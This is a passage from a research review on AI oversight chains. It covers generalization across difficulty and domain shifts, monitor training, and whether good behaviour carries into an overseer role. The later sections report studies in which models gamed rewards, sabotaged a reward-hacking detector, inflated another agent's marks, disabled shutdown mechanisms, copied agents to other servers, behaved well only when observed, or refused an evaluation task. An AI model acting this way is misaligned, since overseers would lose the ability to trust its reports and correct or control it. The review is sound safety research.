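Later work is less optimistic, partly because it measures difficulty differently. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, let AI models determine which questions are hard. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions, and fitted a formula that examiners use for school tests:

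**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)**

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the question is one unit easier and falls to 12% if it is two units harder. A question counts as hard if capable models tend to get it wrong, regardless of how hard people find it.

The researchers sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, then tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the difference grew. When the difference was large, the models sometimes did worse than they had without the training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in many subjects, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but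 its performance dropped quickly in the harder half. The pattern varied between datasets. Training on any one group of grade-school science questions barely affected performance on the others.

These results seem to contradict those of Hase and colleagues, but the two studies often mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found little relation between human ratings of difficulty and their own ratings of difficulty for AI models. One of the hardest questions for models was a third-grade question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving, and one of the easiest was a college question about classifying an enzyme. Many questions that people consider hard are therefore easy for models, which makes the jump from easy to hard look smaller than it is.

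This is a problem for plans that measure steps in human terms, such as Clymer's, which describes agents by how long their tasks would take a person. For an AI overseer, some doublings of that time might be trivial steps and others enormous ones, and people would need the models' own results to tell which.

Kordi and colleagues found that short jumps in difficulty worked better than long ones, which gives some support to small steps. But they didn't train any model through the ten groups in order, and they leave open whether doing so would help. Their models also learned by imitating worked answers, sometimes from little more than a hundred questions, and this method may be especially bad at preparing a model for harder problems.

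Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, did test the order of training. They used artificial arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. In one experiment, models trained on arithmetic problems with one to five steps and then faced problems with as many as 18. Some models met the training problems in order of difficulty and others met them in random order. All of them learned by reinforcement learning, which let them try their own solutions and rewarded correct answers. The share of problems solved by Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smaller models, was:

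| Steps in the problem | No training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 90% | 91% |
| 6 | 16% | 87% | 86% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% | 73% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| 11 or more | 3% | 27% | 28% |

The model improved on problems much longer than any it had trained on, but it became less reliable as the problems got longer. A version with 3 billion parameters still solved 87% of the longest problems. Across models and tasks, working up gradually in training was not consistently better or worse than mixing the problems together.

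This is at most weak evidence against a chain of overseers, because the models had correct answers throughout and both groups trained on the same range of problems. In a closer test, a model trained on five-step problems would label six-step problems for its successor, and so on up to 18 steps.

Mordig and colleagues also found that imitating worked solutions sometimes left models worse at hard problems than before training. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar result. It trained Qwen models on simpler versions of a task, and every method except plain imitation improved their results on harder versions. Some of the decline that Kordi and colleagues measured may therefore come from how their models learned, as well as from the distance. These experiments did not divide the distance into smaller steps.

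With a good enough teacher, the difficulty of the training problems may hardly matter. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models wrote their own answers to mathematics problems and learned from a teacher model's feedback. Training on grade-school problems and training on extremely hard ones both led to large improvements, with final average scores within two points of each other. A varied mixture generally worked better than either extreme. This is a reason to give an overseer practice at many levels, not only the one just below its successor's, but the experiment did not include a weak teacher or a series of steps.

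## Evidence on overseers working outside their training domain

Researchers have tested domain shifts in much the same way as capability shifts. They ask a model to label or score examples from an unfamiliar field, then compare its output with known answers.

### A supervisor from the wrong field

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment with one change. The experiment uses three sets of data:

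- **Source data:** the weak supervisor learns from these examples and their correct labels.
- **Fine-tuning data:** the supervisor labels these examples, and the student trains on its labels.
- **Target data:** the researchers test both models on these examples.

In the original experiment, the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data were all of the same kind. Jeon and colleagues took the supervisor's training data from one source and the other two sets from another. The student therefore trains on the same kind of data it is tested on, and only the supervisor works outside its training domain, like a radiologist who learned on one scanner and has to read images from a different one.

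The first experiment used photographs. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs that had been degraded in one of 19 ways, such as by blur, fog or digital noise. A stronger vision model then trained on those labels.

On undamaged pictures, the student closed about 74% of the gap between its supervisor, AlexNet, and a student trained on correct labels. When results were averaged over two versions of the experiment, the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds of damage. It did worse on six kinds when the researchers used AlexNet unmodified, and on 14 when they first retrained AlexNet's final layer.

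The student was never more than two percentage points less accurate than its supervisor, but it fell further short of what it could have achieved with correct labels. When the researchers reduced the contrast of the pictures, AlexNet was right 9% of the time and the student trained on its labels about 10%, while the same student could have reached 52% with correct labels.

Jeon and colleagues also used shifts that occur in practice, with a larger student:

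| Task | What was new to the supervisor | Supervisor | Student | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wild animals in automatic camera pictures | Camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Land use in satellite pictures | Time period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The PGR, averaged over ten runs, was 0.61 on the everyday objects and below 0.05 on each of the other three tasks.

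The researchers also tried a short chain. A vision model of intermediate size learned from AlexNet's labels and then labelled the pictures for the largest model. This raised the average PGR on the three shifted tasks from 0.02 to 0.07, although on the everyday objects the chain did slightly worse than direct training. In similar tests on text, the extra step lowered PGR in four of five pairings. The intermediate model was more capable than the supervisor but had learned about the new material only from the supervisor's labels. The chain therefore split the difference in capability into smaller steps, but not the difference in domain. In the gradual yearbook experiment, by contrast, the pictures changed a little at each step.

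### Reviews, medical exams and harmlessness

Domain shifts did less damage in the text experiments. In one of them, small language models learned to rate the sentiment of Amazon reviews by one group of customers and then labelled reviews by other customers. Students trained on these labels beat their supervisors in all three pairings of models. But in the two pairings that Jeon and colleagues also tested without a shift, the PGR fell from 0.31 to 0.11 and from 0.53 to 0.30 when the shift was added. The shift itself may have lowered the PGR by more than this, because the students had more training examples in the shifted runs.

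For a medical test, the supervisor was trained on Indian exam questions and then labelled questions from an American exam. It got 25.7% of the American questions right, about the same as guessing among four options. Trained on those labels, a student with 7 billion parameters reached 26.0% and one with 70 billion reached 27.6%. With correct labels, they would have reached 27.6% and 36.4%. The larger student had relevant knowledge that training on the supervisor's labels did little to bring out.

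The test closest to an overseer's job used reward models, which score answers during training. A small reward model learned to predict which of two chatbot answers people found more helpful. The researchers then used its choices to train a student model that was meant to become more harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since the most helpful answer to a question about poison may also be the most dangerous.

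GPT-4o compared the student's answers from before and after this training and judged the later ones more harmless 61.4% of the time. The figure was 59.8% for the weak model and 67.0% for a student trained on correct preferences. This gives a PGR of 0.22, almost the same as the 0.23 from a supervisor trained on harmlessness. The comparison favors the supervisor without that training, because its student had three times as many training examples. It also relies on GPT-4o's judgment of what is harmless.

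### Learning which supervisor to follow

Supervisors that perform similarly on familiar work can differ widely on unfamiliar work. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 copies of a weak model from different random starting points and found that the copies' accuracy varied far more in a new domain than in the old one. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the earlier results which copies would make the best supervisors in the new domain.

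The researchers designed a method called RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg) that lets the student work out which supervisor to follow:

1. The developer trains several weak supervisors, usually three, and has each one label the new examples.
2. The student starts with only those examples on which all the supervisors agree. At this stage, each supervisor has an equal say.
3. The student moves on to all the examples. The label for each one is now a weighted average of the supervisors' answers, with weights that add up to 1.
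4. Training alternates between two adjustments. One moves the student's predictions closer to the combined labels. The other gives more weight to supervisors whose answers match the student's current predictions.

Suppose three supervisors put the chance that a slide shows a tumour at 90%, 80% and 20%. The combined label is 63% with equal weights and rises to 80% if the weights shift to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without the second step, an untrained student might favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble its own first guesses.

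The table compares the PGR from ordinary training, from a simple average of three supervisors, and from RAVEN with three supervisors.

| Shift | One supervisor | Simple average | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera locations | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| New hospital | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| New time period | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| New reviewers, Llama student (8 billion parameters) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
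| New reviewers, Qwen student (7 billion) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| New reviewers, Qwen student (14 billion) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| New medical exam, student with 7 billion | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| New medical exam, student with 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Helpfulness to harmlessness | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

RAVEN had the highest PGR in every row, but some of the absolute improvements are tiny. The PGR of 0.43 on the medical exam reflects an accuracy gain of half a percentage point. On the wild animals, the RAVEN student was right 53% of the time, when 95% was possible.

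In most runs, the student gave the most weight to the supervisor that was best on the new material, although the student never saw a correct answer. On the image tasks, RAVEN did about as well as training on the best supervisor alone, which a developer could not have identified without correct answers. But the runs in which RAVEN failed to find the best supervisor tended to be those where the supervisors differed most in accuracy, and so where the choice mattered more.

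In explaining why RAVEN works, Jeon and colleagues assume that the supervisors' combined answer usually resembles the best supervisor's answer, so a student that begins by imitating the group will end up closest to its best member. But if two of the three supervisors make the same mistake, the combined label follows them, the student learns the mistake, and the method gives those two supervisors even more weight. If all three make the same mistake, their agreement puts the example in the student's initial training, and reweighting the supervisors can't correct it because none of them gave the right answer.

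The method therefore needs supervisors that fail in different ways. The researchers acknowledge that different random starting points may produce less variety than exists among human experts. They also tested supervisors with different designs, and supervisors each trained on data from a different hospital, set of camera locations or time period. RAVEN still had the highest average PGR, but closed only about a tenth of the gap.

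### Monitors trained on neighbouring subjects

If correct verdicts are scarce in a new domain, developers could train an overseer on verdicts from related domains. Martin and Roger (2026) tested this in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* with monitors, language models that classify whether a transcript contains something dangerous. They mostly used Qwen3 models.

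The goal of one study was a monitor that could tell when an AI coding agent had done something dangerous that nobody had asked for. Some models trained on transcripts of agents in other settings, which served as direct training for the task. Others trained only on requests for help with cyberattacks, on requests about chemical weapons, or on film reviews, where they had to say whether the reviewer liked the film.

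The researchers measured how often a monitor gave a randomly chosen dangerous transcript a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guessed would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. Training on the requests about cyberattacks, the nearest subject, produced 75% of the improvement that direct training did. Training on less closely related subjects helped less.

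The cyberattack data still helped when some agent transcripts were available for training, and results were still improving with 14 times as many cyberattack examples as agent transcripts. The models were trained to give an immediate yes or no, but the cyberattack training also helped the smallest one when it reasoned before answering, raising its score from 0.84 to 0.94.

In another test, Martin and Roger asked the models to summarise transcripts in which an agent had done something dangerous. Direct training made a model more likely to mention the dangerous action and more likely to describe it as suspicious. Cyberattack training made a model more likely to call the action suspicious but no more likely to mention it. Training in a neighbouring field may therefore make an overseer more suspicious of the actions it notices without helping it notice more of them.

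Some of the apparent transfer may have had little to do with the subject matter of the training. Training on film reviews was surprisingly good preparation for catching models that secretly worked on a mathematics problem while answering a biology question. Martin and Roger think this was partly because the original model's scores on that task were badly calibrated, so practice at giving verdicts of any kind may have helped.

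The transfer failed in two ways. A model that had learned to flag cyberattacks also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, even though its instructions mentioned only cyberattacks. And when the researchers kept the familiar requests but asked whether the user was French, the model still answered yes to harmful requests, although it had answered this question correctly before the training. Testing only the original question would have missed both faults. Further training on general instructions largely corrected them but slightly reduced the model's performance as a monitor.

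Martin and Roger also ran something like a short chain without correct labels. They had a model reason about each transcript, trained it to give the resulting verdict immediately, and then had the improved model reason about the transcripts again. Performance rose in each of five rounds and came close to that of a model trained on correct labels. Repeated self-labelling reduced error here, but the transcripts stayed the same throughout, and each round could draw on reasoning the model had not used when it answered immediately.

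### Judges that agree and are wrong

Safety researchers often use a language model to judge whether another model's answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four such judges with more than 6,000 human labels. The answers covered different subjects and came from different models, and some were responses to adversarial inputs meant to get around the model's safety training. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Earlier studies had reported that similar judges agreed closely with people.

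The two findings can both be right, because the researchers collected human labels only for answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise and concentrated the sample on cases that confuse judges. The near-chance figure therefore does not estimate how often these judges err in ordinary use. It may be closer to the error rate of an overseer judging a successor trained to win its approval.

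This also explains much of the contrast with Martin and Roger's results. They measured how much training improved a monitor across a whole set of transcripts, which nobody had selected based on a similar monitor's verdicts. A monitor could improve a lot by that measure and still do badly on the cases that an adversary or a training process would find.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several subjects, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Another test measured each judge's accuracy on the answers that all the other judges had misclassified. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right on only 17% to 30% of these answers. RAVEN would probably treat some shared mistakes like these as its easy examples.

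*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes a case in which two leading language models judged the design of an experiment. Xu had built a test in which a monitor had to say whether a service had shown a user their own personal information or somebody else's. The test had 40 domains, each covering a type of personal information, and was meant to be impossible for a monitor that saw only one conversation. Both models approved all 40 domains.

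But the test contained a clue. In 25 of the 28 cases where the values had a natural order, the other person's value was the larger or later one. If both orders were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. Xu found this pattern with a simple count, and three of the original findings did not hold up after the correction. This is a single case, but an automated alignment researcher would have to do the same kind of work, checking whether an experiment can support its conclusion.

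### Testing oversight by analogy

To predict whether an overseer will cope with tasks that people can't check, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* testing it on similar shifts away from its training tasks where people do know the answers. For example, if a reward model trained on simple mathematics can also judge university mathematics, it is somewhat more likely to cope with even harder problems. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel before anyone flies the aircraft.

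They built 69 shifts and tested reward models based on LLaMA, an early family of open language models. Their main measure allows for tasks that the model could not do well under any training:

**elicitation = accuracy on the new task after training on the old one / best accuracy the model can reach with training on the new task**

Reward models often generalized well to very different subjects. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained to judge answers to Python programming problems, had an elicitation of 87% on American history questions. When trained on easy visual puzzles, it reached 75% on much harder ones.

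The researchers then wrote examples to test what the model had learned. After training on ordinary instructions, the model preferred a disobedient answer when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also preferred accurate answers when the instructions explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and it favoured answers that made some common human reasoning mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues think the reward models had learned to favour answers that resemble ordinary internet text rather than to judge whether an answer follows instructions. Across the new tasks, the model chose the correct answer 66% of the time, but it agreed 70% of the time with a simple rule that picks the more predictable text. A good answer to a history question is usually the more predictable one, so a model that relied on predictability could appear to understand instructions. Larger models did better when the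 subject changed but, on average, were no better on examples designed to expose this kind of mistake.

The benchmark consists of 15 of the hardest shifts. It measures how much each training method improved on the simple rule, as a share of the best accuracy the model could reach. A perfect method would have gained about 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4%, and the best method, which works on the model's internal representations, gained 12%. Even that method did no better than guessing, or barely better, on six of the shifts.

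A developer who chose between the methods by their accuracy on familiar work would have picked one that transferred less well. When the researchers trained and tested on the same task, ordinary fine-tuning was right 94% of the time, and the method that transferred best was right 86% of the time.

Smaller models were a better guide to larger ones. Across the 69 shifts, the results of a 13-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the 30-billion model, and a 3-billion model's results had a correlation of 0.74. Developers could learn something about how a future overseer would handle a shift by testing the same shift on a smaller model. But the largest model was only ten times the size of the smallest, and all of them were far weaker than today's systems.

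The basic difficulty persists in later experiments with newer models. Jeon and colleagues' reward models could give a student some useful guidance about harmlessness after training only on helpfulness. But Martin and Roger's monitor, which kept checking for harm when they asked about nationality, had a fault much like the one in the 2023 reward models. The model had learned a shortcut that gave the right answer during training, and it kept using that shortcut when it no longer worked.

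Clymer and colleagues also warn that a reward model used to train another model would have to generalise well in the worst case, not just on average, because the model being trained may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Which shifts caused the failures

How different two subjects look to a person did not predict failure very well. A reward model could transfer from Python to American history, while a monitor failed when the requests stayed the same and only the question it had to answer changed. Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows for this, since two sets of tasks can look alike and still require different rules. A shift was more dangerous when it separated the right answer from something that had usually accompanied it in training. Developers can test whether an overseer relies on such a shortcut, but they have to think of the shortcut first.

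In the experiments with damaged photographs, students closed much more of the gap when their supervisor was more accurate on the new material. When the original AlexNet was the supervisor, it was right more than 35% of the time on four kinds of damage, and its students closed between 10% and 44% of the gap. On the other 15 kinds, AlexNet was right less than 30% of the time, and every student closed less than 6%. Jeon and colleagues also found a strong correlation between each supervisor's accuracy in the new domain and its student's. But measuring that accuracy requires correct answers, as does estimating λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

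Disagreement among overseers can be observed without knowing the correct answers. If overseers that usually agree suddenly stop agreeing, they may be working outside their training domain. But agreement is weaker evidence that they are still within it, since the safety judges often agreed on the wrong verdict.

### When the work is both harder and unfamiliar

Suppose Clymer's 24-month agent makes mistakes on 3% of familiar research projects, 10% of harder research projects and 10% of easy negotiations. If the effects of greater difficulty and a new domain add up, each contributes seven percentage points, and the agent will make mistakes on 17% of hard negotiations. If each effect instead multiplies the error rate by 10/3, the agent will make mistakes on about 33% of them. None of these experiments measured all four combinations of difficulty and domain with the same overseer, so they can't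 show directly which pattern is more common.

Jeon and colleagues' results show that an unfamiliar domain can widen a capability gap. On undamaged photographs, AlexNet was right 56% of the time and the student could reach 64% with correct labels, a gap of eight points. On photographs with reduced contrast, the figures were 9% and 52%, a gap of 43 points. Developers who measured the gap only on familiar work would have underestimated how large it became in the new domain.

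However, a more capable student did not always increase the harm from an unfamiliar domain. With the same supervisor and the same unfamiliar reviewers, the Qwen student with 14 billion parameters closed a larger share of the gap than the one with 7 billion. On the medical exam, two students closed about the same share, although one was ten times the size of the other.

The study of safety judges is less reassuring about combinations of shifts. One judge correctly assessed 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's on the same kind of prompt. Prompts that drew some of the first model's hardest answers to judge drew much easier ones from the second. The researchers concluded that the effect of one shift depends on which others accompany it. Developers who had tested the research agent on harder projects, and separately on easy negotiations, would still not know how well it could judge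 a hard negotiation.

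## Whether good behaviour survives the move into the overseer's role

The 24-month agent might be able to judge a hard negotiation and still give a dishonest verdict. The experiments on capability and domain shifts mostly measured skill. A role shift also raises the question of whether a system that has done its assigned research faithfully will be willing to keep behaving well when it judges or builds other systems.

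### Options that nobody can safely test

Joe Carlsmith calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He divides the situations an AI might face into safe inputs, where it has no way to cause a catastrophe, and dangerous inputs, where it does. Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs as often as they like. They have to infer its behaviour on dangerous inputs from its behaviour on safe ones, because failing a direct test could be catastrophic.

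It is sometimes easy to predict how someone will behave in a situation they have never faced. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. The AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. But developers know much less about an AI than Carlsmith knows about Bob. They may misjudge its behaviour even on safe inputs, they understand little of how it works inside, and it may be hiding its aims from them.

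When Clymer's 12-month agent trains the 24-month agent, it can choose training examples, award scores and decide which test results to report. It could use any of these powers to give its successor aims that people would reject. Developers could rehearse the handover by having the agent train a small model that they delete afterwards. This would give them some evidence about how the agent behaves as a trainer, but the rehearsal is safe only because nobody will rely on the small model. For the same reason, it can't show what the agent would do with a successor that people were going to use.

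Carlsmith thinks it is easier to predict what an AI will do with new options than what it will do after it becomes more capable. He gives the example of a kind and honest person who gets an opportunity to kill you and steal your money. The person's behaviour is harder to predict if they first take a drug that increases intelligence, because the drug might change their character in ways nobody could foresee. Carlsmith would therefore have developers increase an AI's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly, and then widen its options.

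An agent that becomes an overseer without further training fits the easier case, because the agent itself has not changed. Its successor is a more capable system that nobody has watched for long. Developers could still follow Carlsmith's order by testing the successor before giving it any power, but this gets harder further along the chain. A system good enough at manipulation or hacking may be dangerous in an ordinary conversation or on an ordinary computer, which leaves fewer safe inputs to test it on.

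To show how developers might study a shift in advance, Carlsmith imagines an AI that has never met fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout training, the AI could press a button to get more computing power, and it has learned not to. To predict whether it will still leave the button alone when it meets Dolphins fans, developers can keep fans of several other teams out of training and then test whether the good behaviour extends to them. If it does, and the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone, the behaviour will very probably extend to Dolphins fans too.

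People might rehearse the move into the overseer's role by having an AI mark exams, review code and monitor a weaker agent. Carlsmith acknowledges that the step from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any shift that people can rehearse. For example, an examiner has no power over what the candidates will value for the rest of their lives, whereas an overseer may have that power over the AI it helps to train.

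Each handover exposes a new system to new dangerous inputs, so each is a first try. Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that success at one handover is evidence that the method works, and that the trusted AI can then help with the next. Like Clymer, he thinks each generation only has to get the next one right.

### Evidence that good behaviour carries over

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from instructions that were more than 96% English and rarely involved code. InstructGPT could still answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it sometimes replied to those in English.

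Clymer uses results of this kind to argue that good behaviour might survive a much larger shift. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, he imagines that developers train agents on tightly limited tasks, such as writing a piece of code under close oversight, then tell them to prevent an AI takeover and give them broad powers to do it. In the extreme version, the agents could themselves take over. Clymer thinks it at least plausible that agents trained with today's ordinary methods would still follow instructions.

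Clymer also says that he has tried to confuse Claude with tricky ethical dilemmas and found its answers remarkably like those of a trustworthy person. He disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with birth control, a new option that lets people defeat what evolution selected them for. He replies that most people still want children, and that many want their own rather than those of a genetically superior donor.

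Instruction tuning provides real evidence, but of an easy kind of generalization. Disobeying an instruction in French would serve no particular aim, whereas power over a successor would be useful for many aims, so a system with even slightly wrong aims might have a reason to misuse that power. Claude's answers to dilemmas show only what it says it would do, and all of this evidence comes from safe inputs. The reward models that Clymer and colleagues tested in 2023 are also a warning, because they had seemed to learn instruction following when they had partly learned to favour predictable text.

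### Narrow faults with broad effects

If training can spread good behaviour far beyond the examples, it can spread bad behaviour too. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for, without any warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model designed for coding.

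The effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. This suggests that the models had picked up on the apparent intention behind the code.

Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews this work and describes a possible explanation. Models trained on different narrow datasets change internally in nearly the same direction, and one research group argues that training produces the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. This resembles Clymer's explanation of why instruction following spreads, in which the model already has the concept and training only brings it out.

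An overseer is more likely to pick up a narrow fault by accident than from a dataset built to teach it. One such fault is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it does this (*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, 2025). They told models about some ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models.

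The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests. In one test, which came close to an overseer's job, the researchers asked a model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out longer tasks. They called this context-dependent misalignment. Developers who had only chatted with such a model would have found nothing wrong with it. Training a successor is agentic work, so chat tests could miss the same problem in an overseer.

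The researchers also found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is allowed. The model can then cheat without learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The method reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

### A mixed replication

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reproduce these results with models and training software that anyone can download. They used two Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI.

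In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most runs. But in the runs with the most serious misbehaviour, misalignment averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% across six tests. When the models instead learned about these ways to cheat from roughly 70,000 invented documents, the Olmo models began to cheat and the GPT-OSS models did not.

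The worst of those Olmo runs averaged 12.8%. Nearly all of this came from a test about framing a colleague, on which the model misbehaved 65% of the time. It misbehaved 4% of the time on a test about disrupting a monitor. Cheating may not have caused all the misbehaviour, since a comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

In some runs, Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the two versions, and the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but became less misaligned overall. Reward hacking therefore doesn't reliably cause broader misalignment, at least in these models. The researchers couldn't copy Anthropic's training exactly, and they offer several hypotheses for the difference without settling on one. In most runs, they also chose by hand which stage of training to test, usually just after cheating had peaked.

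### Faults that appear only in some settings

Context-dependent misalignment can also arise from much simpler training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied common ways of repairing or preventing emergent misalignment, including diluting the bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards. They asked each resulting model open-ended questions, both in their ordinary form and with a feature resembling the bad training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

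| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions that recall the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which 20% contained fish and a poison | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions with a fishing or seafood theme |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
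| Insecure code requested for teaching and similar purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The result in the bottom row makes one of Betley and colleagues' controls less reassuring, though the same training had hardly any effect on GPT-4o. The row above it is more encouraging, because later training on good data removed most of the hidden misbehaviour as well as the visible kind.

When a cue brought out misbehaviour, the misbehaviour extended beyond the cue's subject. A model that had learned from insecure code could give harmful advice on other subjects when it had to format its answer like code. The cues could also be hard to guess. In one experiment, inoculation prompting usually stopped a model from adopting a villain's identity under ordinary conditions, but the identity came back when the researchers reused the training prompt, and sometimes when they gave the model the opposite instruction.

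These experiments used small amounts of supervised training, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning and had their models reason before answering. Misaligned answers became less frequent when Dubiński and colleagues moved closer to those conditions. When cued with the original training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's responses and 11.6% of the time after learning from its own.

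When an AI becomes an overseer, its instructions, tools and work format all change at once. Suppose the 12-month agent had learned to cheat in a few training environments that involved automatic scoring. Its research reports might show no sign of this, but its new job, which is full of scores and tests, might trigger the cheating. Or the new role might not resemble those environments at all. Developers who don't know which training examples were faulty can't easily tell whether the new role will resemble them closely enough to trigger cheating.

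In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment varies a lot from one test question to another. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This may help to narrow the search for questions that reveal misalignment, but someone would still have to think of each question.

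### Overseers that favour what they judge

An overseer may favour work that resembles its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. A model may simply find its own style clearer, so this preference need not involve loyalty. In a chain where each successor learns from its overseer's answers, the successor's work may come to closely resemble the overseer's, including its mistakes.

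*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, tested something closer to dishonest oversight. In a fictional company, a model had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the files that contained it. If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down. Nobody told the model to protect the agent. In one task, the model had to mark 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark.

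All eight models in the study sometimes protected another AI agent by inflating its marks, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying it to another server. The highest rates of this behaviour came from tasks that gave the model control of files and settings. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the agent before. Some models marked honestly only when they believed people were watching.

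Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the task openly, saying that shutting the agent down would be unethical. An overseer that refuses openly has not done its job, but its developers know they need another one.

Kahn contrasts this with research from Google DeepMind on models that scheme to avoid their own shutdown. The scheming almost disappeared when the researchers removed wording that stressed how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording. Her team doesn't know why the models acted as they did, but considers role-playing one possible explanation.

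An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers had also got different results when they retested Gemini 3 Flash, so the 99.7% figure may no longer describe that model.

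The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and the models were about as lenient towards the person. This makes special loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation for the leniency. But an overseer that is too lenient with everyone would still approve successors it should reject.

In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected the agent less, though the decline was uneven. Judging progress by one kind of misbehaviour can be misleading, as results from a smaller Olmo model show. Its combined misbehaviour rate barely changed over three stages of training (16.3%, 17.5%, then 15.1%). But the contribution from copying the agent elsewhere fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points, while the contribution from behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

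The agents in these tests were the model's colleagues, not successors it had built, so an overseer in a chain might be more lenient or less. Developers could avoid telling an overseer what will happen if it gives a low mark. But an overseer that runs its successor's training would have to know what happens to a version that fails, so withholding this would be difficult.

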